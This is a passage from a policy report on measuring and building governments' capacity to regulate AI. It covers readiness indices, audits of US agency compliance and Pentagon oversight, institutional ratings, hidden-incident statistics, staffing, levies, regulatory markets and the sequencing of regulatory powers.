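### Indices of readiness for AI

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, whose 2025 edition ranks 195 governments. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index scores 174 economies on their digital infrastructure, workforce, innovation and regulation.

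The Oxford and IMF indices are closer to the subject than a general index, but a government can earn some of the points with documents alone. In the 2024 edition of the Oxford index, publishing a national AI strategy was enough for full marks on "vision". The IMF's regulation score partly reuses the World Bank's figures on government effectiveness, so it shares their weakness.

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) examines OECD, IMF and World Bank indicators for the United States, China and France. The indicators show different resources and trends in the three countries, but hardly measure whether an institution can correct its mistakes. An institution can do so only if evidence of a problem reaches somebody with the authority to order a change, and a workable alternative exists. A ministry that can't move its data to another cloud provider, for example, may have to keep a system it knows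 is faulty. Tran did not measure the ability to correct mistakes either, but proposes studying individual decisions to assess it.

Averaging can also hide a weakness. A country that scores 90 for strategy, 90 for infrastructure and 15 for enforcement has the same average, 65, as a country that scores 65 on all three. Only the second could enforce a demanding law. A low readiness score is therefore more reliable evidence of weak capacity than a high score is of strong capacity.

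### Records of what agencies did

A more direct method is to list everything an institution is legally required to do and check whether it did it. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, applied this method in late 2022 to two executive orders and a statute on the US government's own approach to AI. They found 45 requirements, searched public documents for evidence on each, and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was vague.

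About 27 percent of the requirements could be verified as carried out. Agencies had missed 16 percent, and the evidence on the remaining 58 percent was inconclusive. The true rate could therefore have been anywhere from 27 to 84 percent, a range that reflects poor public records as much as poor performance.

One requirement was that agencies publish plans for regulating AI. The order did not make clear which agencies it covered, and when the researchers asked an official, they got no answer. They settled on 41 agencies, five of which had published a plan. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while the Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes that let it regulate AI and four planned regulatory actions. Both departments count equally in a simple tally of published plans.

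*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise for newer requirements, using information public by October 2024. It found that 30 of 35 large agencies (86 percent) had published a compliance plan or a statement about whether they used AI. That is a big improvement on the earlier five of 41, although the two groups of agencies differ.

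The plans look weaker on closer reading. Of the 42 agencies of all sizes that filed a plan, 25 said they were developing guidance on generative AI, 14 mentioned safeguards, and only nine (21 percent) explained how the safeguards would work. Among publicly named chief AI officers, 89 percent already had another senior job. Excluding the Defense Department, agencies that requested money for the role asked for an average of $270,000, roughly the cost of one employee.

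#### The Pentagon audit

Outside researchers can only count what agencies publish, whereas government auditors can question officials and read internal documents. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, examined how the Pentagon oversees its use of AI. In 2022 the department adopted a plan for "Responsible AI" with 64 lines of effort, such as developing tools and training. By February 2026, the office in charge had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

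Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the audit also found 29 of the 64 lines of effort still incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said they had met problems during that period that the council could have helped with. The office said it was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it reorganised.

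The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February. That is 126 for each person in the office, compared with about 38 if every post were filled. The office does not have to review every use, since the armed services and defence agencies carry out much of the plan. This probably helps explain how the department completed 55 percent of the lines of effort with 30 percent of the office's posts filled.

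Neither percentage shows whether the weapons and software are safe, so the auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. These ten projects are too few to represent all 378. Four respondents said that no requirements for their project matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their project's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

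A vacancy rate can also be calculated only after someone has decided how many posts are needed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Defense Department could not fully identify which employees belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills, so nobody could calculate a vacancy rate for all of its AI work at the time.

The rate also doesn't show why posts are empty. In January 2026 the department adopted a strategy that called for an "AI first" force and put speed ahead of most other goals, so its leaders may not have wanted a larger oversight office. The department has since accepted the auditors' recommendations to address the office's staffing needs and give the council a charter. If the posts are still empty in a year, a lack of will becomes the more likely explanation.

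### Structured ratings

Some important qualities of an institution are hard to count, such as whether people can challenge its decisions. In April 2026 Rost rated six arrangements for governing AI, or proposed as models for it, on six dimensions drawn from political theory:

- *Legitimacy* means that the people whom a decision binds could accept the reasons given for it.
- *Accountability* means that those in charge of the AI have to provide information, answer for their conduct and face consequences.
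- *Corrigibility* means that somebody outside can correct or halt the AI system.
- *Non-domination* means that the people affected can effectively contest decisions.
- *Subsidiarity* means that authority lies at the lowest level of government that can use it well.
- *Resilience* means that the arrangement keeps working when part of it fails.

Rost wrote down in advance what would count as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each dimension. The arrangements appear from left to right in order of how capable the AI is, except for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Rost included as an analogy.

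| Dimension | Sentencing software in US courts | FDA review of AI medical devices | EU AI Act | Nuclear inspection (analogy) | UK AI Security Institute | Developers' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strained | Strong | Strained | Strong | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained | Failing | Strained |
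| Non-domination | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strong | Adequate | Strained |
| Resilience | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

The FDA has one rating of strained or failing, the UK institute has four, and the voluntary commitments have six. Non-domination is weak in five of the six arrangements and legitimacy in four. Rost suggests that these two are often weak because they require people to understand what an AI system is doing, whereas a regulator can order a system shut down without understanding it.

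The ratings omit much of what makes an institution thick. None of the six dimensions measures expertise, so having engineers, which the EU's AI Office lacks, does little to raise the UK institute's ratings. Rost also judged the arrangements' design more than their performance, and did so before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect.

All 36 ratings come from one person, who also designed the framework. Rost admits that three of them are borderline, including the EU's "adequate" for subsidiarity and for resilience. If a second rater marked both as strained, the EU's count of weak ratings would rise from three to five, and the Act would look worse than the UK institute. Large projects that rate democracies use many experts and measure how much they disagree, and Rost recommends the same for AI.

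The ratings also cannot separate the effect of weak institutions from the effect of more capable AI, because the most capable AI in the table is overseen by the youngest institutions. This problem is already visible in the FDA's case, and more raters would not solve it. The most informative comparison would be a mature regulator with legal power over frontier models, but none exists.

### Why a quiet record can mislead

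Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, gives reasons to distrust accident counts as a measure of institutional capacity. A capable state should have fewer accidents, and counting them might seem more objective than rating institutions. But Niu argues that a smoothly digitised administration can absorb complaints before they become public. The title refers to officials in imperial China who gained power by similarly controlling which information reached the emperor.

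Niu tested part of this argument on ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. The main model is:

incident(i, t) = a(i) + b × online(i, t − 1) + c × t + controls + error

*Incident* is 1 if the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, contains at least one entry for country i in year t, and 0 otherwise. *Online* is the previous year's score, from 0 to 1, on a United Nations index of how many government services people can use online. Each country has its own constant, a(i), so the model compares a country with itself over time and ignores lasting differences between countries. The term c × t allows for a general trend. The controls include income, urbanisation and high-tech exports.

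| Outcome | Effect of online services (b) | Standard error | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident in the database, linear model | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80 country-years, 10 countries |
| Any incident in the database, logit model | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48 country-years, 6 countries |
| Incidents per million people (log) | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80 country-years, 10 countries |

In the linear model, a rise of 0.1 in the online services score is associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance that the database has any incident for that country and year. This result is significant only at the 10 percent level. In the logit model, which uses odds instead of probabilities, the same rise is associated with a fall of about 47 percent in the odds. This result is significant at the 5 percent level, but the model must leave out four countries whose outcome never changed. Niu found no link between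 the score and the rate of incidents.

These results are fragile, and Niu fairly calls the test a "plausibility probe". The United Nations publishes its index every two years, so about half of the annual scores contain no new information. Niu describes the incident rate as a measure of what happens once an incident is on record, but that model uses all 80 country-years, including those without any incident. The database also covers failures by private companies, such as self-driving car accidents, and it is not obvious how better government websites would reduce news reports of them.

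The argument about visibility does not depend on the regression. The number of recorded incidents is the number of failures multiplied by the share that becomes public. If one country has 100 failures a year and 20 percent become public, it records 20 incidents. If another has 200 failures and 5 percent become public, it records 10. The second country would look safer, with half as many recorded incidents, even though it had twice as many failures.

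Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how failures can stay hidden. An automated system issued debt notices to welfare recipients, and officials presumed the notices were correct. Recipients had to prove them wrong, and many could not. The scale of the harm became clear only after years of complaints and a royal commission. Niu adds the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which rigid enforcement also harmed families for years in a highly digitised state. Two scandals do not show that administrations with few reported failures are usually hiding them, and Niu accepts that the data fit equally well with the explanation that capable states prevent more failures.

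A regulator can partly separate the two explanations by comparing independent sources. Suppose companies report 20 incidents in a year, outside researchers find 15, and five appear on both lists. Companies reported five of the 15 incidents that researchers found, which suggests that they report about a third of all incidents and that the true total is around 60. This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. If both groups mostly notice the most visible incidents, the lists overlap more than they would by chance, and the true total is higher than 60. Similarly, a rise in reported incidents after a new reporting law may mean that the law is working.

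### A checklist for a regulator

In *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, argued that regulators need to prepare for AI together and share scarce expertise, because AI cuts across their areas of responsibility. The question about links in the checklist below addresses that concern. Five other questions cover the remaining components of a thick institution, and the last two come from implementation tracking and the problem of hidden incidents.

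The agency and its figures are invented. A result below 25 percent scores 0, 25 to 49 percent scores 1, 50 to 74 percent scores 2, and anything higher scores 3.

| Question | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how many flaws do staff find in test reports with 20 planted flaws? | 14 of 20 (70%) | 2 |
| Resources: how many technical posts have someone in them? | 18 of 40 (45%) | 1 |
| Formal authority: how many of the changes it ordered did companies make? | 9 of 10 (90%) | 3 |
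| Independence: how many critical findings did it publish unaltered? | 6 of 8 (75%) | 3 |
| Durability: how much of its budget is secure for three years? | 30% | 1 |
| Links: how many requests for help did other regulators answer in time? | 7 of 12 (58%) | 2 |
| Duties: how many required inspections did it finish on time? | 12 of 60 (20%) | 0 |
| Visibility: how many incidents found by outsiders had companies already reported? | 4 of 16 (25%) | 1 |

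The agency scores 13 out of 24 but completes only a fifth of its inspections. If it hired 12 more engineers, its score for resources would rise from 1 to 3 and its total to 15, even if the new staff had inspected nothing. The lowest scores are therefore more useful than the total. This agency could probably run a disclosure scheme, because its staff can spot poor reports and companies obey its orders. It is not ready to license models, because applicants would either wait for years or get approvals without a proper review.

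The cut-off points are arbitrary, and an agency that scores itself has an incentive to be generous. Two people, at least one of them from outside the agency, should score it separately and compare their reasons. An outside scorer might give this agency 1 for independence instead of 3 after learning that both findings it held back concerned the country's largest AI developer.

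## How governments can build capacity

A regulator that has filled fewer than half of its technical posts can compete for engineers, borrow them, share them with other regulators or have private bodies do the work. These methods differ in cost and in whom the regulator depends on.

### Pay and hiring

*Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, lists higher private salaries as one of the main reasons regulators struggle to recruit specialists. A legislature can let an agency pay more than the civil service scale allows, and several American financial regulators already do. If an engineer costs an agency $250,000 a year on the ordinary scale and $450,000 on a special one, paying 40 engineers the higher rate adds $8 million a year. That is far less than the $216 million that one mistaken 30-day stop to a training run could waste in the earlier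 example.

Permission to pay more doesn't fill posts quickly. In 2014 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security design a separate pay system for cybersecurity specialists, but the department didn't launch it until November 2021. Direct hiring, which lets an agency skip the usual ranking of candidates, is faster, and the Biden administration used it to recruit AI specialists from late 2023. But new federal employees have little job protection, and some of those specialists lost their posts when the Trump administration dismissed recent recruits in early 2025.

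An agency also has to keep the people it hires. If the EU's enforcement unit of 36 people hired 20 a year and lost 15 percent of its staff each year, it would have about 83 people after four years, far short of the 160 that the think tanks want by 2030. It would eventually level off at about 133, when departures matched new hires. To reach 160 in four years, it would have to hire about 44 people a year. Higher pay can reduce departures, but it may just move specialists between governments, since Transformer found former AI Office employees at the UK institute.

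Training existing officials is cheaper. In *Learning as infrastructure*, Ballesteros (2025) wants governments to budget for continuous learning as they do for any other utility, and cites Singapore's compulsory AI course for all public servants. Officials would learn how AI systems work and how to buy them, manage their risks and commission audits. Ballesteros, who leads a training unit at GovTech Deutschland, draws on experience and gives no measurements of what the training achieves. A short course could help a city office notice that an employer's bias audit is missing, but it won't teach anyone to judge a frontier developer's safety tests.

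### Borrowed staff

In a secondment, an expert works for the government for a limited time and then usually returns to their previous employer. American universities can lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, extendable by two more, and the agency can reimburse the salary. Canada plans to bring 50 leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into its public service. A secondment can give an agency up-to-date knowledge within months, but the agency loses that knowledge when the expert leaves unless permanent staff have learned it.

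An engineer on loan from an AI company might favour that company. Von Knebel reports mixed evidence on movement between regulators and industry more generally. Some studies find that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, presumably because toughness shows competence. Other research finds that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their last year in office. Banning regulators from taking industry jobs for a year or two after they leave reduces the temptation to favour industry, but it can also deter good candidates who want to be free to take those jobs.

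A sensible compromise for an AI regulator is to keep staff seconded from companies off their employer's cases and to pair each with a permanent official. University researchers have fewer direct conflicts of interest, though some depend on industry funding, and they may know less about how companies currently train their largest models.

### Shared laboratories and industry levies

Several regulators can share one testing laboratory. Twenty-seven national authorities with six AI engineers each would need 162 in total. If each authority needed laboratory work only a fifth of the time, a shared laboratory could do that work for all of them with about 33. The authorities should still keep two engineers each to ask the right questions and interpret the answers, which brings the total to 87. The EU's AI Act already provides for testing centres that advise national authorities.

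The main risk is that every authority will need the laboratory at once, for instance after an accident with a widely used model. A mistake in the laboratory's methods would also affect the decisions of all 27 authorities.

A levy can pay for such a laboratory or for the regulator itself. Unlike the FDA's application fees, it doesn't depend on how many products a company submits. An authority with 200 staff at $250,000 each would cost $50 million a year, or about $8.3 million for each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord.

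Under its Digital Services Act, the EU already charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide annual net income to fund their supervision. A company that makes a loss pays nothing, which would be a serious flaw in an AI levy because a frontier developer can lose money. A charge based on the computing power used for training would avoid this. In September 2025 an EU court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set the method of calculation in the wrong kind of legal act, so the legal details need care. A legislature should also fix the amount itself, because companies gain a say in how an agency works if it has to renegotiate the amount with them every few years, as the FDA does.

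### AI tools for regulators

AI can also reduce the work that needs human specialists. A regulator might receive 1,000 incident reports a year, of which 20 describe serious problems. If a program flags 90 percent of the serious reports and 5 percent of the others, staff read 67 reports instead of 1,000 and find 18 of the 20 serious ones. If they also read a random tenth of the 933 unflagged reports, they have about a 19 percent chance of finding at least one of the two serious reports the program missed. The random sample matters even more once companies learn what wording the program misses.

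Public bodies have begun to use such tools. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, has an AI strategy and uses AI in its audits, according to ECA Journal (2026). The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025 to summarise reports of side effects and help review trial plans. Within weeks, employees told CNN that it had invented studies. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a reviewer still has to check a claim against the original document before acting on it.

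An AI regulator has an additional problem, because the best models come from the companies it supervises. It might have to give one developer's model confidential documents about a rival, and it could lose access to the model during a dispute with the supplier. Running an open-weight model on its own computers avoids both risks, but that model will be some months behind the best ones. The regulator can test whichever model it chooses by checking whether it finds planted flaws, as it would test its own staff.

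Government departments also need time to change how they work before AI tools help much. In October 2026, outside advisers urged the European Commission to appoint AI officers by mid-2027 and to test new uses of AI in two or three volunteer departments by the end of that year (EconoTimes, *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes*, 2026).

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments buy much of the capacity they lack, or more exactly that they make companies buy it. The system would work like this:

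1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits, after they show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every company in the industry has to hire one of these regulators, and can switch to another.
4. The private regulator sets requirements, monitors the company and can fine it. One that supervises self-driving cars might analyse data from the vehicles to spot risky behaviour before it causes a crash.
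5. The government measures the results and can suspend or revoke a private regulator's licence.

The private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and convenience, while the licence keeps them from competing on leniency. Hadfield and Clark expect the profits to attract investment in better methods of supervision, which they doubt public bodies could develop. A private regulator could also work in many countries. If one government accepted statistical tests of facial recognition software and another insisted on a check of its training data, a developer could hire one regulator licensed in both countries.

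The state still needs officials who can choose a meaningful outcome, judge whether a private regulator's methods work, measure the results independently and withdraw a licence even when powerful clients object. It also has to stop one private regulator from dominating the market. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. They also warn that governments may not invest enough in oversight, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the FAA's supervision of Boeing.

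The saving is much smaller at the AI frontier, which has only a few developers. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition is hard to sustain in an industry of two or three companies. If five private regulators shared six frontier developers, most would have a single client and could not afford to lose it.

Results are also hard to measure when disasters are rare. Suppose a careful private regulator's clients cause a serious accident once in 50 years on average, and a careless one's clients once in 25. The chance of five years without an accident is about 90 percent for the careful regulator and 82 percent for the careless one. A government that looked only at accidents would probably renew both licences. To tell them apart, it would have to examine the regulators' methods, which takes the expertise that the market was supposed to replace. The proposal suits hiring software better, because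 a government can measure error rates or differences between groups of applicants every year.

#### What governments have tried

No government has adopted the whole system for frontier AI, but several have adopted parts of it. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits, but it did not become law that year. New York City's hiring law requires employers to buy an audit, but the city does not license the auditors or set a maximum level of bias. The White House Accord also requires companies to hire auditors but does not define who is qualified.

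The EU has started to address evaluators' qualifications. The AI Office held a workshop on the independence and expertise that outside evaluators of the most capable models should have, and published a report on it (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). It has also asked for expert advice on evaluators who work inside a developer (European Commission, *Call for participants*). These are early steps towards licensing evaluators, and the AI Office would need more staff to inspect their work.

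Medical device manufacturers in Europe choose and pay a government-authorised private body to certify them. Under the older rules, one such body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, missed a fraud at PIP, a French maker of breast implants that was secretly using industrial silicone. TÜV certified PIP's quality system and announced its visits in advance. France was able to uncover the fraud in 2010 because it still had its own government inspectors. The EU later made unannounced visits compulsory.

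### Designs meant to last

A government that has hired good people needs to stop the next government from dispersing them. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026), a paper from the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, proposes a research institute outside government with its own endowment. The institute would differ from the two usual public designs in what it could do and how long it might last.

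| | Statutory agency | Unit inside a ministry | Endowed research institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The legislature passes a law | A minister can create it within months | Donors set up a trust |
| Money | Public budget, levy or both | The ministry's budget | Income from about $250 million |
| Power over companies | Whatever the law grants | Usually none of its own | None |
| Main threat | Hostile leaders and staff cuts | A new minister with other priorities | Donors' influence, or work that nobody uses |

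The institute Wallsten proposes would have 14 resident scholars and cost about $12 million a year. It would assess every year whether companies' safety policies really constrain them, analyse accidents, and study when rules help or do harm. It would not need access to the companies' models. Wallsten compares it to the RAND Corporation, whose researchers developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence over roughly fifteen years. He also describes RAND's failures, such as its faith in rational behaviour during the Vietnam War.

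Wallsten argues that the existing alternatives are fragile. Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, although the institute was influential and had outside funding. The American AI Safety Institute went on testing models after it was renamed, and the British one has more technical staff than ever, so Wallsten overstates the case in saying that the United States "dismantled" its institute and that something similar happened in Britain. A better example of fragility is that the administration could stop the American body's public reports without changing any law.

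A statute protects an agency better than a minister's decision does, but not completely. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was established by statute and gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of Congress's annual budget. Yet in February 2025 its acting director, whom the president had chosen, told staff to stop almost all work and requested no new money from the Federal Reserve. Long fixed terms and limits on dismissing an agency's leaders would help where the constitution allows them.

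Spending $12 million a year from the $250 million endowment takes 4.8 percent, so the fund lasts indefinitely only if it earns at least that much above inflation. If it earned 3 percent above inflation, it would run out after about 33 years. Wallsten suggests that AI companies provide much of the money, with no seats on the board, no veto and no right to take the money back. These rules would protect the institute from later pressure, but Wallsten also says that founders have the most influence when an institution is created, so someone other than the companies should choose the first trustees.

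An endowed institute could publish findings that embarrass both the government and the companies. It would have no power to demand documents or stop a release, so it would complement a regulator, not replace one.

#### The European strategy

In September 2026, a group of economists, former politicians and AI researchers published *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues, 2026), which covers public institutions, economic strength and protection from AI-related shocks. It makes more than 40 recommendations, including bringing leading AI expertise and technology into the EU's institutions, according to trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). The group also wants member states to form an alliance to secure supply chains, and wants Europe to lead the world in testing and security technology.

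Expertise is a small part of this programme's cost. Monika Schnitzer, who convened the group, puts the investment needed for data centres at around €1.3 trillion by 2030. Two hundred specialists at €200,000 each would cost €40 million a year, about 0.003 percent of that sum. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes an alliance of willing states, which could start before all 27 governments agree. They could begin with a shared testing laboratory.

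The strategy also reveals a possible conflict of interest. It focuses on guaranteeing Europe's access to foreign frontier models because developing European ones would be extremely expensive. Officials negotiating for that access may hesitate to fine the companies that supply the models. New experts would therefore be more useful in a body separate from the negotiators.

### Capture and abuse

Companies have more reason to try to influence an AI authority when it is stronger. Von Knebel describes three ways they can do so: offering officials money or future jobs, building loyalty and a sense of belonging to the same group, and controlling the information that officials receive. A company can hide a problem by sending too little information, or by sending so much that nobody finds it.

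Keeping the authority weak doesn't solve this, because an agency without its own engineers depends most on what companies tell it. The design of advisory groups also matters. An EU expert group that wrote guidelines on AI ethics had only four ethicists among its 52 members, and the final text left out proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* used a better procedure, in which industry experts could comment on drafts but had no vote or veto. Two Peruvian regulators publish a table of the comments they receive and their reasons for accepting or rejecting each one, so outsiders can see whether companies got what they asked for and why.

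Politicians can also abuse a regulator's power even when companies have not captured the regulator. A government that can block a model could threaten to do so unless the developer changed the model's answers to political questions. China's review already controls such answers openly. The US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that a company can at first do little against an order with no published standard.

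A law can reduce this danger by letting the government block models only for defined risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and not for the lawful opinions they express. It can require written reasons, make emergency orders expire after a few weeks, and give companies a fast appeal to a body with its own technical staff. These safeguards work only while the government obeys courts. If that is in doubt, a legislature has good reason to withhold the power to block models and rely on disclosure and liability rules instead, even though these give the government less control.

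### Which powers should come first?

Institutions may also grow too slowly for AI. A new agency can take years to hire and train its staff, while developers release new frontier models within months. Wallsten's institute would need a decade or more for its main work. A regulator doesn't have to match the developers' pace in everything, however, if its first duties suit a small staff and teach it what it needs for the next ones. One workable order would be:

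1. *Reports and information.* Companies report serious incidents and answer formal questions, and the law protects employees who report problems. A small team can penalise a company for not answering, and the reports show it which dangers are real.
2. *Testing and supervised audits.* The agency gains the right to test models and inspect auditors' work once its staff can find most of the flaws that outsiders plant in sample test reports.
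3. *Approval before release.* Developers of frontier models need permission to release them once the agency has completed several trial reviews on time. It adds other kinds of models only if it can keep up.

From the beginning, governments should probably have a temporary power to stop a release, as Frances Kelsey's handling of thalidomide suggests. A short expiry date limits the damage if officials are wrong.

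The economist Steven Callander, whom Wallsten cites, makes the strongest argument for moving faster. He describes the regulation of a new industry as a race between policymakers learning how to regulate and companies gaining the political power to shape the rules. If legislators don't discuss licensing until the agency is ready, the companies may by then be strong enough to prevent it.

Legislators can pass all three stages in one law, with the later powers taking effect once the agency passes the tests. Relying only on fixed dates is risky, as the EU found when it had to postpone its high-risk rules. The law could also set a final date, so that a hostile government couldn't delay licensing forever by refusing to hire anyone. If the agency still wasn't ready by then, developers would have to pay for reviews by outside experts whom the agency chose, and an independent auditor would report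 to the legislature on why the posts were empty.
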